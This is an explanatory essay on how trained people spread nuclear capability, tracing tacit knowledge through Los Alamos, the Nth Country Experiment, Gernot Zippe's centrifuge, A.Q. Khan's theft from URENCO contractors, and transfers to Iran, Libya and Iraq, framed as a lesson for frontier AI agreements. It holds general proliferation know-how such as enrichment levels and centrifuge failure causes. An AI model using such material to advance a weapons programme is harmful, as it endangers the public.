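# Trained people as a channel for spreading nuclear and frontier AI capability

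## What can a trained person carry home that a document cannot?

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. Efforts to prevent nuclear proliferation concentrate mostly on uranium, plutonium and the machines that produce them, but people carry capability too. Since the 1940s states have sent students and engineers to foreign laboratories, hired foreign specialists, and welcomed home nationals who had worked in other countries' nuclear industries. The best-known case is A.Q. Khan, who worked for a contractor to the European enrichment consortium URENCO before he built Pakistan's centrifuge programme. An international agreement on advanced AI could raise a similar issue if it included staff rotations, fellowships or joint laboratories, because many of the participants would eventually go home.

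How much that matters depends on the know-how involved. Know-how here means the practical ability to make a technology work, whether or not someone has written it down.

### The technologies

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. One of the two usual ways to get it is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of this isotope. Most power reactors run on 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers prefer around 90. The standard enrichment machine is the gas centrifuge, a thin-walled cylinder that spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands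 of them.

The other way to get material for a weapon is to produce plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing means dissolving the spent fuel and separating the plutonium chemically. Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, so an engineer who learns to run a fuel plant has learned much of what a weapons programme needs to make its material.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information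 for that purpose. The treaty therefore restricts weapons while encouraging the spread of nuclear competence. Inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no comparable way to measure what a visiting engineer has learned.

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by using specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model without knowing how its developers made it. A stolen bomb drawing is much less useful, because the thief still has to make every part. But the weights do not contain the experience of the people who trained the model, and someone trying to build its successor might badly need that experience.

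### Two kinds of knowledge and three routes

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, store and copy, such as drawings, code and supplier lists. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", a definition taken from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. People acquire it by practice or from someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research. Most people can ride a bicycle but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride by handing over a list of instructions.

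Laboratory work involves plenty of knowledge that documents don't convey. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article for the CIA's journal, describes the early spread of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often could not build one until they had hired somebody from Berkeley. The need for a trained person can also change over time. Today a firm can buy a particle accelerator from a supplier, and much of the skill that a few Berkeley graduates once had is now built into the equipment.

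Know-how can cross a border with a person in at least three ways, and they differ in what arrives.

When an employee leaves with documents, most of the value is in the explicit knowledge they contain, which colleagues at home can use even if the employee didn't understand all of it. Khan did this, though he also brought experience.

A trainee may return home with skills, usually legally and with the host's agreement, sometimes under a programme of peaceful cooperation. There may be no stolen file to find, because the useful part is what the trainee learned by doing. Carrigan argues that this route has mattered most. In her reading, successful programmes drew their scientists almost entirely from their own citizens, sent many of the first generation abroad for training, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work.

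A foreign expert may come to teach. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, seems to have taught Iranians to make fast-acting detonators, according to a 2011 IAEA report and commentary on it that Dennis cites. But visiting experts do not always teach. According to the history that MacKenzie draws on in *Knowing Machines* (1996), Chinese scientists remembered the two Soviet weapons designers sent to help them in the late 1950s as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. When the designers went home in 1960, they left behind some shredded papers on implosion, which the Chinese could still read and use.

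### What bomb programmes had to learn by doing

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the main argument for the importance of tacit knowledge in this field. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and the last designers had no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent it more than copy it. The claim sounds extravagant, and this section is more concerned with the evidence behind it, which MacKenzie reprints in full.

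The idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once the plutonium existed. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, guessed in 1942 that the theoretical problems would take three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

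Some of the surprises were gaps in explicit physics. Reactor-made plutonium emitted far more stray neutrons than expected, which ruled out the simple "gun" design, in which one piece of fissile material is fired into another. The laboratory had to turn to implosion, in which a shell of shaped high explosive squeezes a plutonium core until a chain reaction takes off. Much of the remaining work was practical. Staff had to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles, find crucibles that would hold molten plutonium, and set off the whole explosive shell almost simultaneously. The physicists' early work on implosion was too formal to help much. Most of the simple physical intuitions reportedly came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British specialist in fluid motion and an early example of the foreign expert who comes to teach.

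MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, American designers had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code, built on decades of test data, but they still described their work as an art. A recruit with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and gave up. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States ranged from about fifty to about seventy.

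These witnesses had a reason to say that their judgement depended on tests, because the United States was debating a ban on nuclear testing and the claim helped the case against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit the problem and reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either, which seems a fair answer. They also admit a second weakness. Most of the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly tuned weapons with little margin for error, whereas a country's first bomb can be large and crude, and much of the physics then leaves more room for error.

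Other countries' attempts to copy the American bomb are more telling. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium implosion weapon in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design team, decided that copying it was the safest course. He asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the Fuchs material had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat the calculations and experiments.

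Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty mission members who had worked at Los Alamos, spread widely across the laboratory's divisions. After American law ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them reconstructed a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with, because no Briton had done that job. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, including over 1,000 working on weapons, who were filling gaps in badly shrunken explosive castings with PVC tape.

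The British case is a good guide to what returning trainees bring home. A large laboratory divides its work finely, so each person who leaves takes home a part of it. The mission returned with a sound outline of the whole bomb and practical skill in the particular tasks its members had worked on.

The dates are also worth setting side by side. These come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology, with the durations worked out from their years.

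| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier successful team | Set out to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Every later programme took longer than the original, even with the knowledge that a bomb was possible, which fits the tacit-knowledge account. But the British programme, the only one with experienced people, was slower than the Soviet programme, which had only the papers. This was partly because Stalin put the bomb ahead of nearly everything, while the British project had fewer resources and had to compete with other state bodies for skilled staff. If priority can outweigh having twenty Los Alamos veterans,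 we cannot tell from the table how much the veterans helped. All these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken by itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how many months or years a design takes.

They also report that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, which a strong version of the theory would not predict. The early failures came inside the United States. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, but its first two tests, in 1953, fizzled. Dennis presents this as a case of missing skill, while noting that Livermore was also trying something completely different from Los Alamos. Its designers had deliberately chosen a new core material, uranium hydride, so the failures may owe as much to novelty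 as to the lack of a teacher.

Iraq's experience suggests that buying equipment may not make up for a lack of skilled people. Before 1991 it acquired vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for making explosive lenses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs, much of it from Western firms. After the Gulf War, inspectors found at least five successive bomb designs but no finished one, and one American weapons designer considered them all primitive. Skill was not the only obstacle, since an Israeli air raid in 1981 had closed off Iraq's plutonium route. Still, the diagnosis that MacKenzie and Spinardi report was a shortage of skilled personnel for both enrichment and weapon design. American officials have also said that China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, and that the Pakistanis then needed several years to master implosion.

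### A bomb designed from open sources

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Livermore's own managers. In 1964 they asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any classified information. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967. It was called the Nth Country Experiment because France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts wondered how many more countries would follow.

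The rules survive in declassified records that the National Security Archive (2025) has published with large parts blacked out. The design had to have a "militarily significant" yield, and a small nation had to be able to build it in small numbers to gain influence in its foreign relations. The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because Livermore's managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrow might give something away. The precaution shows that the managers thought people could convey a good deal to each other without writing it down.

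Dobson and Pipkorn chose a plutonium implosion weapon. The team's report said that a uranium gun would have been finished much sooner, but implosion offered more room for development and was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that the government of a small country might care more about quick results than an appealing problem. The team finished the design by the end of 1966, after about three man-years of work. The drawings apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to build the device. After their last briefing, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who had edited the project's report, told Dobson and Selden that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

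This seriously weakens any claim that a first fission bomb cannot be designed without help from someone who has built one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes further and concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion, since Dobson and Selden never had to make plutonium, machine it, assemble a weapon or run the full series of experiments that a real design would need. Nautilus itself reports that when they wanted a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. A real country would have had to build the apparatus, work through failed trials and learn to tell a bad measurement from a bad design. The Soviet and British teams had spent much of their time on that sort of work.

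The project also estimated what was needed besides the drawing. Fifty kilograms of plutonium required a 200-megawatt reactor and the associated processing plants, which would cost about $60 million in the money of the day. Running them would take several hundred people, all of whom would have needed training somewhere, and their salaries and the fuel would cost another $10 million a year.

When an audience member asked whether any three physicists could have done what the experimenters did, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They had never seen a weapon design, but they knew how to do independent research, a skill people learn largely from other researchers. Frank also did not think he had shown that documents were enough. According to the National Security Archive, he told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts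 about fission weapons, but that most technical people would consider it much harder to transfer understanding.

So the two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Competent physicists can work out what a simple fission bomb should look like from library sources. Making one takes an organisation with many people who can do unfamiliar work with difficult materials, and documents save much less time on that part.

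### Iran's centrifuges

When Iran began assembling gas centrifuges, it had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. They "turned to powder", said Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, in a 2006 television interview that Carrigan cites. The engineers did not know why at first, but eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands and leaving minute traces of sweat and skin on them.

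The machines spun at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The outward acceleration at the wall of a rotor is ω²r, where ω is the rate of rotation in radians per second and r is the radius. At the lower speed, and assuming a radius of five centimetres for illustration, the acceleration is roughly 200,000 times gravity. A milligram of residue on one side of the rotor would then pull outwards with the force of a 200-gram weight, and the direction of that pull would rotate a thousand times a second.

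Iran's engineers learned by trial and error, without a teacher, to wear fabric gloves when assembling centrifuges. According to Carrigan, they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work in the process. The story comes from one official, who had good reason to present his engineers as self-reliant, so the details deserve some caution, but the general account is believable. An experienced assembler from another country's plant would have noticed on the first day that they were working with bare hands.

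Carrigan uses the story to show how important tacit knowledge is, but the need for gloves was tacit only in the sense that it was missing from the documents the Iranians had. Anybody could have told them by letter or telephone, and once they knew, they could put it in a manual. Weapons designers could not write down the feel they build up over ten years, even if asked. A short visit may be enough to learn something like the need for gloves, but acquiring a designer's feel takes a long apprenticeship or a long period of trial and error.

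The lack of a teacher doesn't have to end a programme in either case. Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, and he calls the missing knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay varies greatly between steps. The gloves probably delayed Iran by weeks, while implosion took Pakistan several years even though it already had a proven design.

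## How did the gas centrifuge travel with the people who had worked on it?

The centrifuges that Iran's technicians assembled with bare hands came from a design that had already crossed several borders. It usually travelled with someone who had worked on it, and the first of these people was a prisoner of war.

### Gernot Zippe

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges during the Second World War but gave them up because the trial machines kept breaking down. After the war, the Soviet Union took up the idea with the help of captured German and Austrian specialists. One was Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had researched radar and aircraft propellers for the German air force. NEI Magazine's *Tracking the technology*, a history by the proliferation consultant Jack Boureston, describes how the physicist Manfred von Ardenne got Zippe out of a detention camp in the summer of 1946 and took him to an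 institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. There Zippe ran the experiments for a team under Max Steenbeck, a former director of Siemens.

Few people expected much of the work. A returned prisoner told American intelligence that one of the Germans doubted that the centrifuge would ever be of industrial use, according to a CIA report published by the National Security Archive. By the early 1950s, though, the team had machines that ran for long periods without crashing. NEI Magazine also mentions an estimate that German specialists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by as much as five to ten years. This is hard to believe for the bomb itself, because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and exploded in 1949, before Zippe's team had its best results.

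When the Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, they did not let him take any notes or reports. "I had it in my head," he told William Broad of the New York Times in 2004, in an interview reprinted in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, he was astonished to find that Western researchers were far behind his old team. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, brought him to Washington that year for a full briefing. In 1958 it recruited him to repeat the Soviet work at the University of Virginia, and he did so within two years in a small laboratory.

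This is strong evidence that one person can carry a technology without bringing any papers, but Zippe had unusual advantages. The machine was small, and he had been the lead experimenter on a team of about sixty at Sukhumi. The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos had each seen a much smaller share of a larger project. Zippe's hosts were also better prepared than most, because Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia had been separating isotopes with centrifuges since the 1930s.

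Other people could now learn from the machine as well as from Zippe. Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, put together a team of no more than 15 people who drew on the Soviet design. In 15 months they learned to make every component themselves and to run a cascade, a set of centrifuges that pass the gas from one to the next. Some of Zippe's knowledge was also on paper by then, in his progress report on the unclassified Virginia project. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), a blog post on the machine's history, takes its photograph from that report.

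American officials became uneasy about how far centrifuge technology might spread. They had already seen Brazil seek it in 1954, when it secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn from Wilhelm Groth, a wartime centrifuge researcher, while openly trying to buy three machines. The occupation authorities blocked the sale, but historians still don't know what the chemists did there. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in 1960 and 1961 to classify their further work on centrifuges. British experts warned that enough was already public for a country to build inefficient machines that could still make weapons material. Secrecy was tight inside the United States, where by late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information about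 nuclear weapons.

Zippe had left by then. The US government had asked him to change his citizenship and join its secret programme, which reminded him too much of his Soviet years, and he went back to Europe in 1960 to work in industry, mainly in West Germany. His knowledge allowed the faltering European projects to progress rapidly. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop the technology together, and URENCO followed in 1971. The consortium needed drawings, manufacturing reports and a network of outside firms to make the parts, so a visitor could copy far more than Zippe had been allowed to bring out of the Soviet Union.

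### Khan at FDO, 1972 to 1975

Abdul Qadeer Khan left Pakistan for Europe in 1961 as a student. He studied in West Berlin and Delft, married in the Netherlands and took a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven in Belgium. In May 1972 he started work at FDO, a technical consultancy in Amsterdam that did research for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in URENCO. URENCO never employed him, as a British MP insisted in the Commons (Hansard, 1979). But FDO wanted him hired, and a contractor's employee could still get at the consortium's secrets.

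URENCO's rules should have kept Khan from seeing classified centrifuge information. A worker from outside the three partner countries needed approval from a joint committee of their governments to see it. A secret Dutch inquiry of 1979, quoted in Albright's *Peddling Peril* (2010), considered it "highly unlikely" that the Dutch economics ministry would have agreed. FDO avoided asking the committee by describing the job as metallurgical research and estimating that Khan would see nothing secret enough to require approval. His supporters there added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle, and nobody checked afterwards whether he had applied for citizenship. The Dutch security service, the BVD, looked into him and found nothing suspicious. The ministry then cleared him only for low-level Dutch information, not for anything from Britain or Germany.

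In practice, the limit on Khan's access had little effect. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, dates his first visit to the enrichment plant at Almelo to 8 May 1972, within a week of his starting work. He had no clearance for the plant, but he went back many times with his employers' consent. Albright confirms that Khan went there but doesn't date the first visit. Khan was popular and brought his colleagues small presents from his holidays in Pakistan. They came to regard him as a key materials expert for the whole Dutch project and stopped worrying about what he was allowed to see. His job also took him to several of the companies that made URENCO's parts and equipment.

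On 18 May 1974 India exploded its first nuclear device. In September Khan, who was still bitter about Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971, wrote to the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. Late that year he got the assignment that gave him the German designs. UCN was in a hurry to set up a German centrifuge in the Netherlands, according to a veteran of the programme cited by NEI Magazine, and had many German documents to translate. Khan, who was fluent in German and Dutch, did the work in a temporary building at Almelo known as the "brain box", where, Laufer reports, he had 16 days of unsupervised access.

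It is still unclear when Khan began collecting information for Pakistan. By his own account, he was a patriot who came forward after India's nuclear test. URENCO officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him early in his time at FDO and told him to stay for a couple of years. A UCN employee who visited German and Swiss suppliers in 1974 found that Khan had been making separate inquiries there, which hints at an early start. The 1979 inquiry judged it unlikely that Pakistan's government had planted him. If Khan's version is right, even a thorough background check in 1972 might have found nothing, because he had not yet decided to help Pakistan.

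A.Q. Khan met Bhutto in Karachi during the Christmas holiday of 1974. He then advised Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), who recommended a secret centrifuge programme. The PAEC put another engineer, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, in charge, and S.A. Butt, an official at the embassy in Brussels, did the buying. A.Q. Khan went back to Amsterdam, so for most of 1975 the programme had someone inside FDO who could look things up. He took home packets of classified drawings. He also proposed that his wife translate classified reports, and FDO accepted although she had no clearance. Albright reports that a steady supply of design information and supplier lists reached Butt through an unidentified intermediary.

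The purchases soon attracted attention. In August 1975 Butt telephoned an American-owned electrical company, claimed to work for a Belgian nuclear firm, and asked about equipment whose only known use was at URENCO. The company became suspicious, and word reached UCN. In the autumn a French company received an order from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels and could see that it was based on a particular UCN report. UCN officials then overheard Khan asking suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel.

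UCN alerted the economics ministry, but the minister, Ruud Lubbers, decided against an immediate arrest. He feared that URENCO's secrets would reach its American and Japanese competitors, and he later admitted that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment". In October FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work. BVD officers followed him and found no clear evidence of espionage. Laufer says that Dutch intelligence had been monitoring Khan since soon after he joined FDO, which would mean that three years of monitoring achieved very little. In Albright's more detailed account, the surveillance started only after these warnings.

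Khan left for Pakistan with his family on 15 December 1975, supposedly on holiday. According to Laufer, he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. He resigned by letter in January, and FDO sent him a testimonial that wished him luck. The Dutch government did not investigate what he might have taken. It also did not tell Britain and Germany, although it had a treaty obligation to tell them.

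Lubbers later claimed that Washington had asked the Dutch to watch Khan and leave him alone. That seems doubtful for 1975, because the CIA's station chief in the Netherlands at the time has flatly denied it and says he did not even know Khan's name. But Laufer reports that American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan on two later occasions, in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

### Kahuta and the Dutch courts

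Khan joined the PAEC in 1976 and soon came into conflict with it. In July Bhutto gave him independent control of enrichment, and his new organisation built its plant at Kahuta. The organisation first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and it carried out its first nuclear tests in May 1998. Khan's old rivals at the PAEC had developed the first generation of weapons.

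Senior American officials did not learn of the centrifuge project until 1978. Nuclear Monitor (2004) recounts that in July of that year an anonymous source told a British MP about a shipment of electrical equipment to Pakistan. A group of Dutch officials, the Bos working group, then investigated the affair, and the government gave parliament an edited version of their findings early in 1980. The full text, *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979), stayed secret until 22 December 2005.

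The criminal case covered only a small part of what Khan had done. Dutch justice officials announced an investigation in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant because extradition was impossible, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear history. The case rested on two letters in which Khan had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, according to the Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005). In October 1983 a court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

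Prosecutors did not retry the case. They could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or obtain any of the documents he had taken there. The reversal therefore left open whether he was guilty, and even the conviction had concerned his letters, not the drawings. The criminal file later went missing. *Overzicht documenten*, a Dutch government list of papers on the affair, includes a November 2005 report by the state archives inspectorate on the file's disappearance.

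### How much did he learn?

Khan and the Pakistani government later implied that he had stolen nothing sensitive and had developed his machines from general information. The Dutch record makes this very hard to believe, but it leaves some doubt about how much he took.

The version that parliament saw in 1980 was cautious. In a 2004 letter to parliament, the foreign minister, Ben Bot, said it mentioned a "serious suspicion" that Khan had stolen blueprints, which is less than a finding that he did. Nuclear Monitor makes the stronger claim that the inquiry concluded he smuggled blueprints out of the country. Bot's wording is probably the safer guide because he was describing the document to parliament.

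The Dutch radio programme Argos obtained a copy of the secret version, which went further than the public one. *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a press release from Argos's broadcaster, VPRO, quotes the secret version's conclusion that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. The officials also thought that he could have seen drawings of the 4M, the most modern Dutch centrifuge at the time, which the public version does not mention. Argos argued that the officials' own appendices removed any doubt, because a handwritten list of Khan's assignments included translating reports on how to manufacture parts for the 4M and doing metallurgical research for it.

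The list is good evidence because it came from FDO's own records, and FDO had every reason to play down what it had let Khan see. But it shows only that he worked on particular parts of the machine. Even if he could have gathered all of FDO's knowledge, he may not have done so, and FDO was only one of URENCO's contractors. However, Khan had also seen German designs at Almelo, so his knowledge was not limited to FDO's own work.

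The centrifuges that inspectors examined in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004 provided a further check. They were of a type called the P-1, Pakistan's first model. In February 2004 the IAEA traced the P-1 to an early German design. In January 2005 the trade newsletter NuclearFuel quoted a senior official involved in both investigations, who called this a mistake and said that the "finger prints" were Dutch. The newsletter also found resemblances to the 4M. Laufer still gave the German origin later that year, but Albright agrees with NuclearFuel that the P-1 came from a Dutch design, which Pakistan preferred because it was considerably easier to build than the German ones. The Dutch origin seems better supported, but it doesn't prove that Khan personally took the 4M. The Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade asked whether other people might have leaked it.

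By the time the full inquiry came out, few people in Dutch politics still doubted that Khan had taken secret centrifuge information to Pakistan. One member of parliament called it a fact in a January 2006 debate (Tweede Kamer, *Affaire-Khan*, 2006).

### What were the designs, contacts and skill worth?

Long before Khan, the AEC tried to estimate how much outside assistance would help a country that wanted centrifuges. The National Security Archive's account of a 1964 Union Carbide study gives the following times to develop a centrifuge plant. The example countries come from the company's 1960 study, which used the same three classes.

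| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with technical advisers and imported equipment |

In these estimates, outside knowledge saved an industrial country two or three years, while a non-industrial country could not succeed without outside knowledge, advisers and foreign equipment. Khan could supply some of each, and Pakistan, which started its programme in 1975, had enough material for a weapon roughly ten years later. The match between the estimates and Pakistan's progress may be partly luck, because the study was a contractor's forecast made before any developing country had tried.

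The designs spared Pakistan most of the work of inventing a centrifuge. Its first two models were copies of Dutch and German machines, and its engineers could start using the drawings without Khan beside them, since the first orders for components went out while he was still in Amsterdam. How much time this saved depends on what Pakistan could have done without the designs. R. Scott Kemp, a former State Department science adviser, thinks nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He found that 14 of them succeeded with only minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Pakistan is a poor test of this claim because it never had to rely on a simple machine and its own industry.

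The supplier contacts were probably worth at least as much as the drawings. Pakistan's industry could not make the special metals or the precise parts. Khan later wrote that developing that capacity would have taken so long that the project would have died in its early stages, and he called his contacts at European manufacturers "an invaluable asset". He had a motive to stress them, because the other explanation for his success was theft. But Burr also concludes that espionage was not enough without the secret networks that bought the equipment, and Albright made a similar point at an event described by the Wilson Center. The scale of the purchases supports their view. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, refers to the export of 6,500 special tubes from the Netherlands.

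Some of Khan's contacts were friends, and nobody else could have used those friendships as easily, even with a copy of his list of companies. Henk Slebos, who had known him as a student at Delft, became one of his main suppliers, and in 1985 a Dutch court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison for exporting an advanced instrument to Pakistan. He was apparently still supplying parts in 2001, when he shipped 10,000 that matched an old Dutch centrifuge, according to a report cited by Lewis (2006) in *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms*. Pakistan had stopped using that machine by about 1985, so the parts were probably for resale. Boer, vd Keur and colleagues (2004), in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, add that some of Khan's former teachers and colleagues helped him deliberately and others without realising it.

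The value of Khan's personal skill is harder to judge. He once told a colleague that he knew all the secrets of the project and could make a centrifuge himself. His later requests for help suggest that he couldn't, or not in the numbers that Pakistan needed. In January 1976 he wrote to Frits Veerman, a close colleague at FDO, and asked him to empty his filing cabinet and give the contents to his wife. He also asked for the home address of another colleague, who was an expert in mass-producing centrifuge components. Veerman refused, but later learned that Khan had reached the man anyway. The letters in the criminal case also asked for technical details. Khan had worked for three and a half years as a metallurgist and translator, and that had not taught him how to run a factory.

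Khan's experience made what he brought more useful, because he could read the drawings and judge what a part required. In late 1975 he described some steel tubes for a particularly difficult component to a representative of one of UCN's suppliers, in enough detail for the representative to sketch them, which a courier carrying the same documents could not have done. Khan was less skilled than Zippe, who had brought deep expertise but no papers to a laboratory that already understood centrifuges. Khan brought a great many papers to Pakistan, which had no centrifuge industry, and he bought much of what was missing from the firms that had supplied URENCO.

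### Iran, Libya and North Korea

From the mid-1980s Khan used his buying network to sell centrifuge technology. By Laufer's account, he ordered twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and when Pakistan moved to its second centrifuge model, he had surplus parts for the first. His customers got a package of drawings, components, some assembled machines and introductions to suppliers.

Iran told inspectors that it had received centrifuge blueprints through a foreign intermediary in about 1987. By 1995, it had also received over 2,000 components and sub-assemblies. Pakistan may also have trained Iranians, since the two countries are thought to have agreed secretly in 1986 or 1987 that at least six Iranians would study in Pakistan. NEI Magazine also says that equipment suppliers probably taught Iranians to use their machines. Burr notes that analysts disagree about whether the Pakistani transfers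 gave Iran a meaningful head start.

The dates and details are least certain for North Korea. Khan visited the country at least 13 times before 2004 and seems to have begun supplying it with old centrifuges and drawings in about 1997, possibly in exchange for missile technology.

Libya bought the most complete package and did the least with it. In the 1980s it had failed to produce a working centrifuge with a European expert's help. From 1997 Khan's network sold it 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200, and in 2000 Libya ordered components for 10,000 of a more advanced type. Khan reportedly received more than $100 million. When IAEA inspectors examined the advanced components and a precision machine shop in January 2004, they found everything still boxed. Libya clearly did not lack money or designs. The network also offered training, and the IAEA was looking into courses that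 Libyans had attended on several continents. But Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, before it could show whether they had learned enough.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and said he had initiated the transfers himself. President Musharraf soon pardoned him. The government has maintained that it knew nothing, although Khan travelled to North Korea with military personnel and claimed that a former army chief was aware of the deal with that country.

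### German engineers in Iraq

Khan also offered to help Iraq in late 1990, according to an Iraqi memo that inspectors found in 1995. Iraq apparently turned him down because it suspected a trap. By then it had found other teachers.

Iraq's centrifuge programme struggled at first, but in the late 1980s it obtained help from German engineers who knew URENCO's machines through MAN Technologie, a German company that partnered with the consortium. According to NEI Magazine, at least two MAN experts helped with centrifuge design and development. They also handed over blueprints for an early German centrifuge and a nearly complete set for a far more advanced one. Inspectors later found drawings in Iraq with the markings of Uranit, URENCO's German partner. Iraqi agents may have obtained further plant designs from another German firm, Interatom.

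With this help Iraq built a modified version of an early URENCO machine and tested it shortly before the Gulf War began in January 1991. The programme had been floundering, so this progress is the clearest sign that the engineers made a difference. It is harder to say whether their advice or their blueprints mattered more, since Iraq received both from the same people. Iraq was still far from having a working plant. It planned to have a cascade of 500 machines running in 1996, several years after its engineers had a design and experts to explain it. It relied on foreign companies for the equipment, including a German firm called H+H Metalform, much as Khan had relied on URENCO's suppliers.

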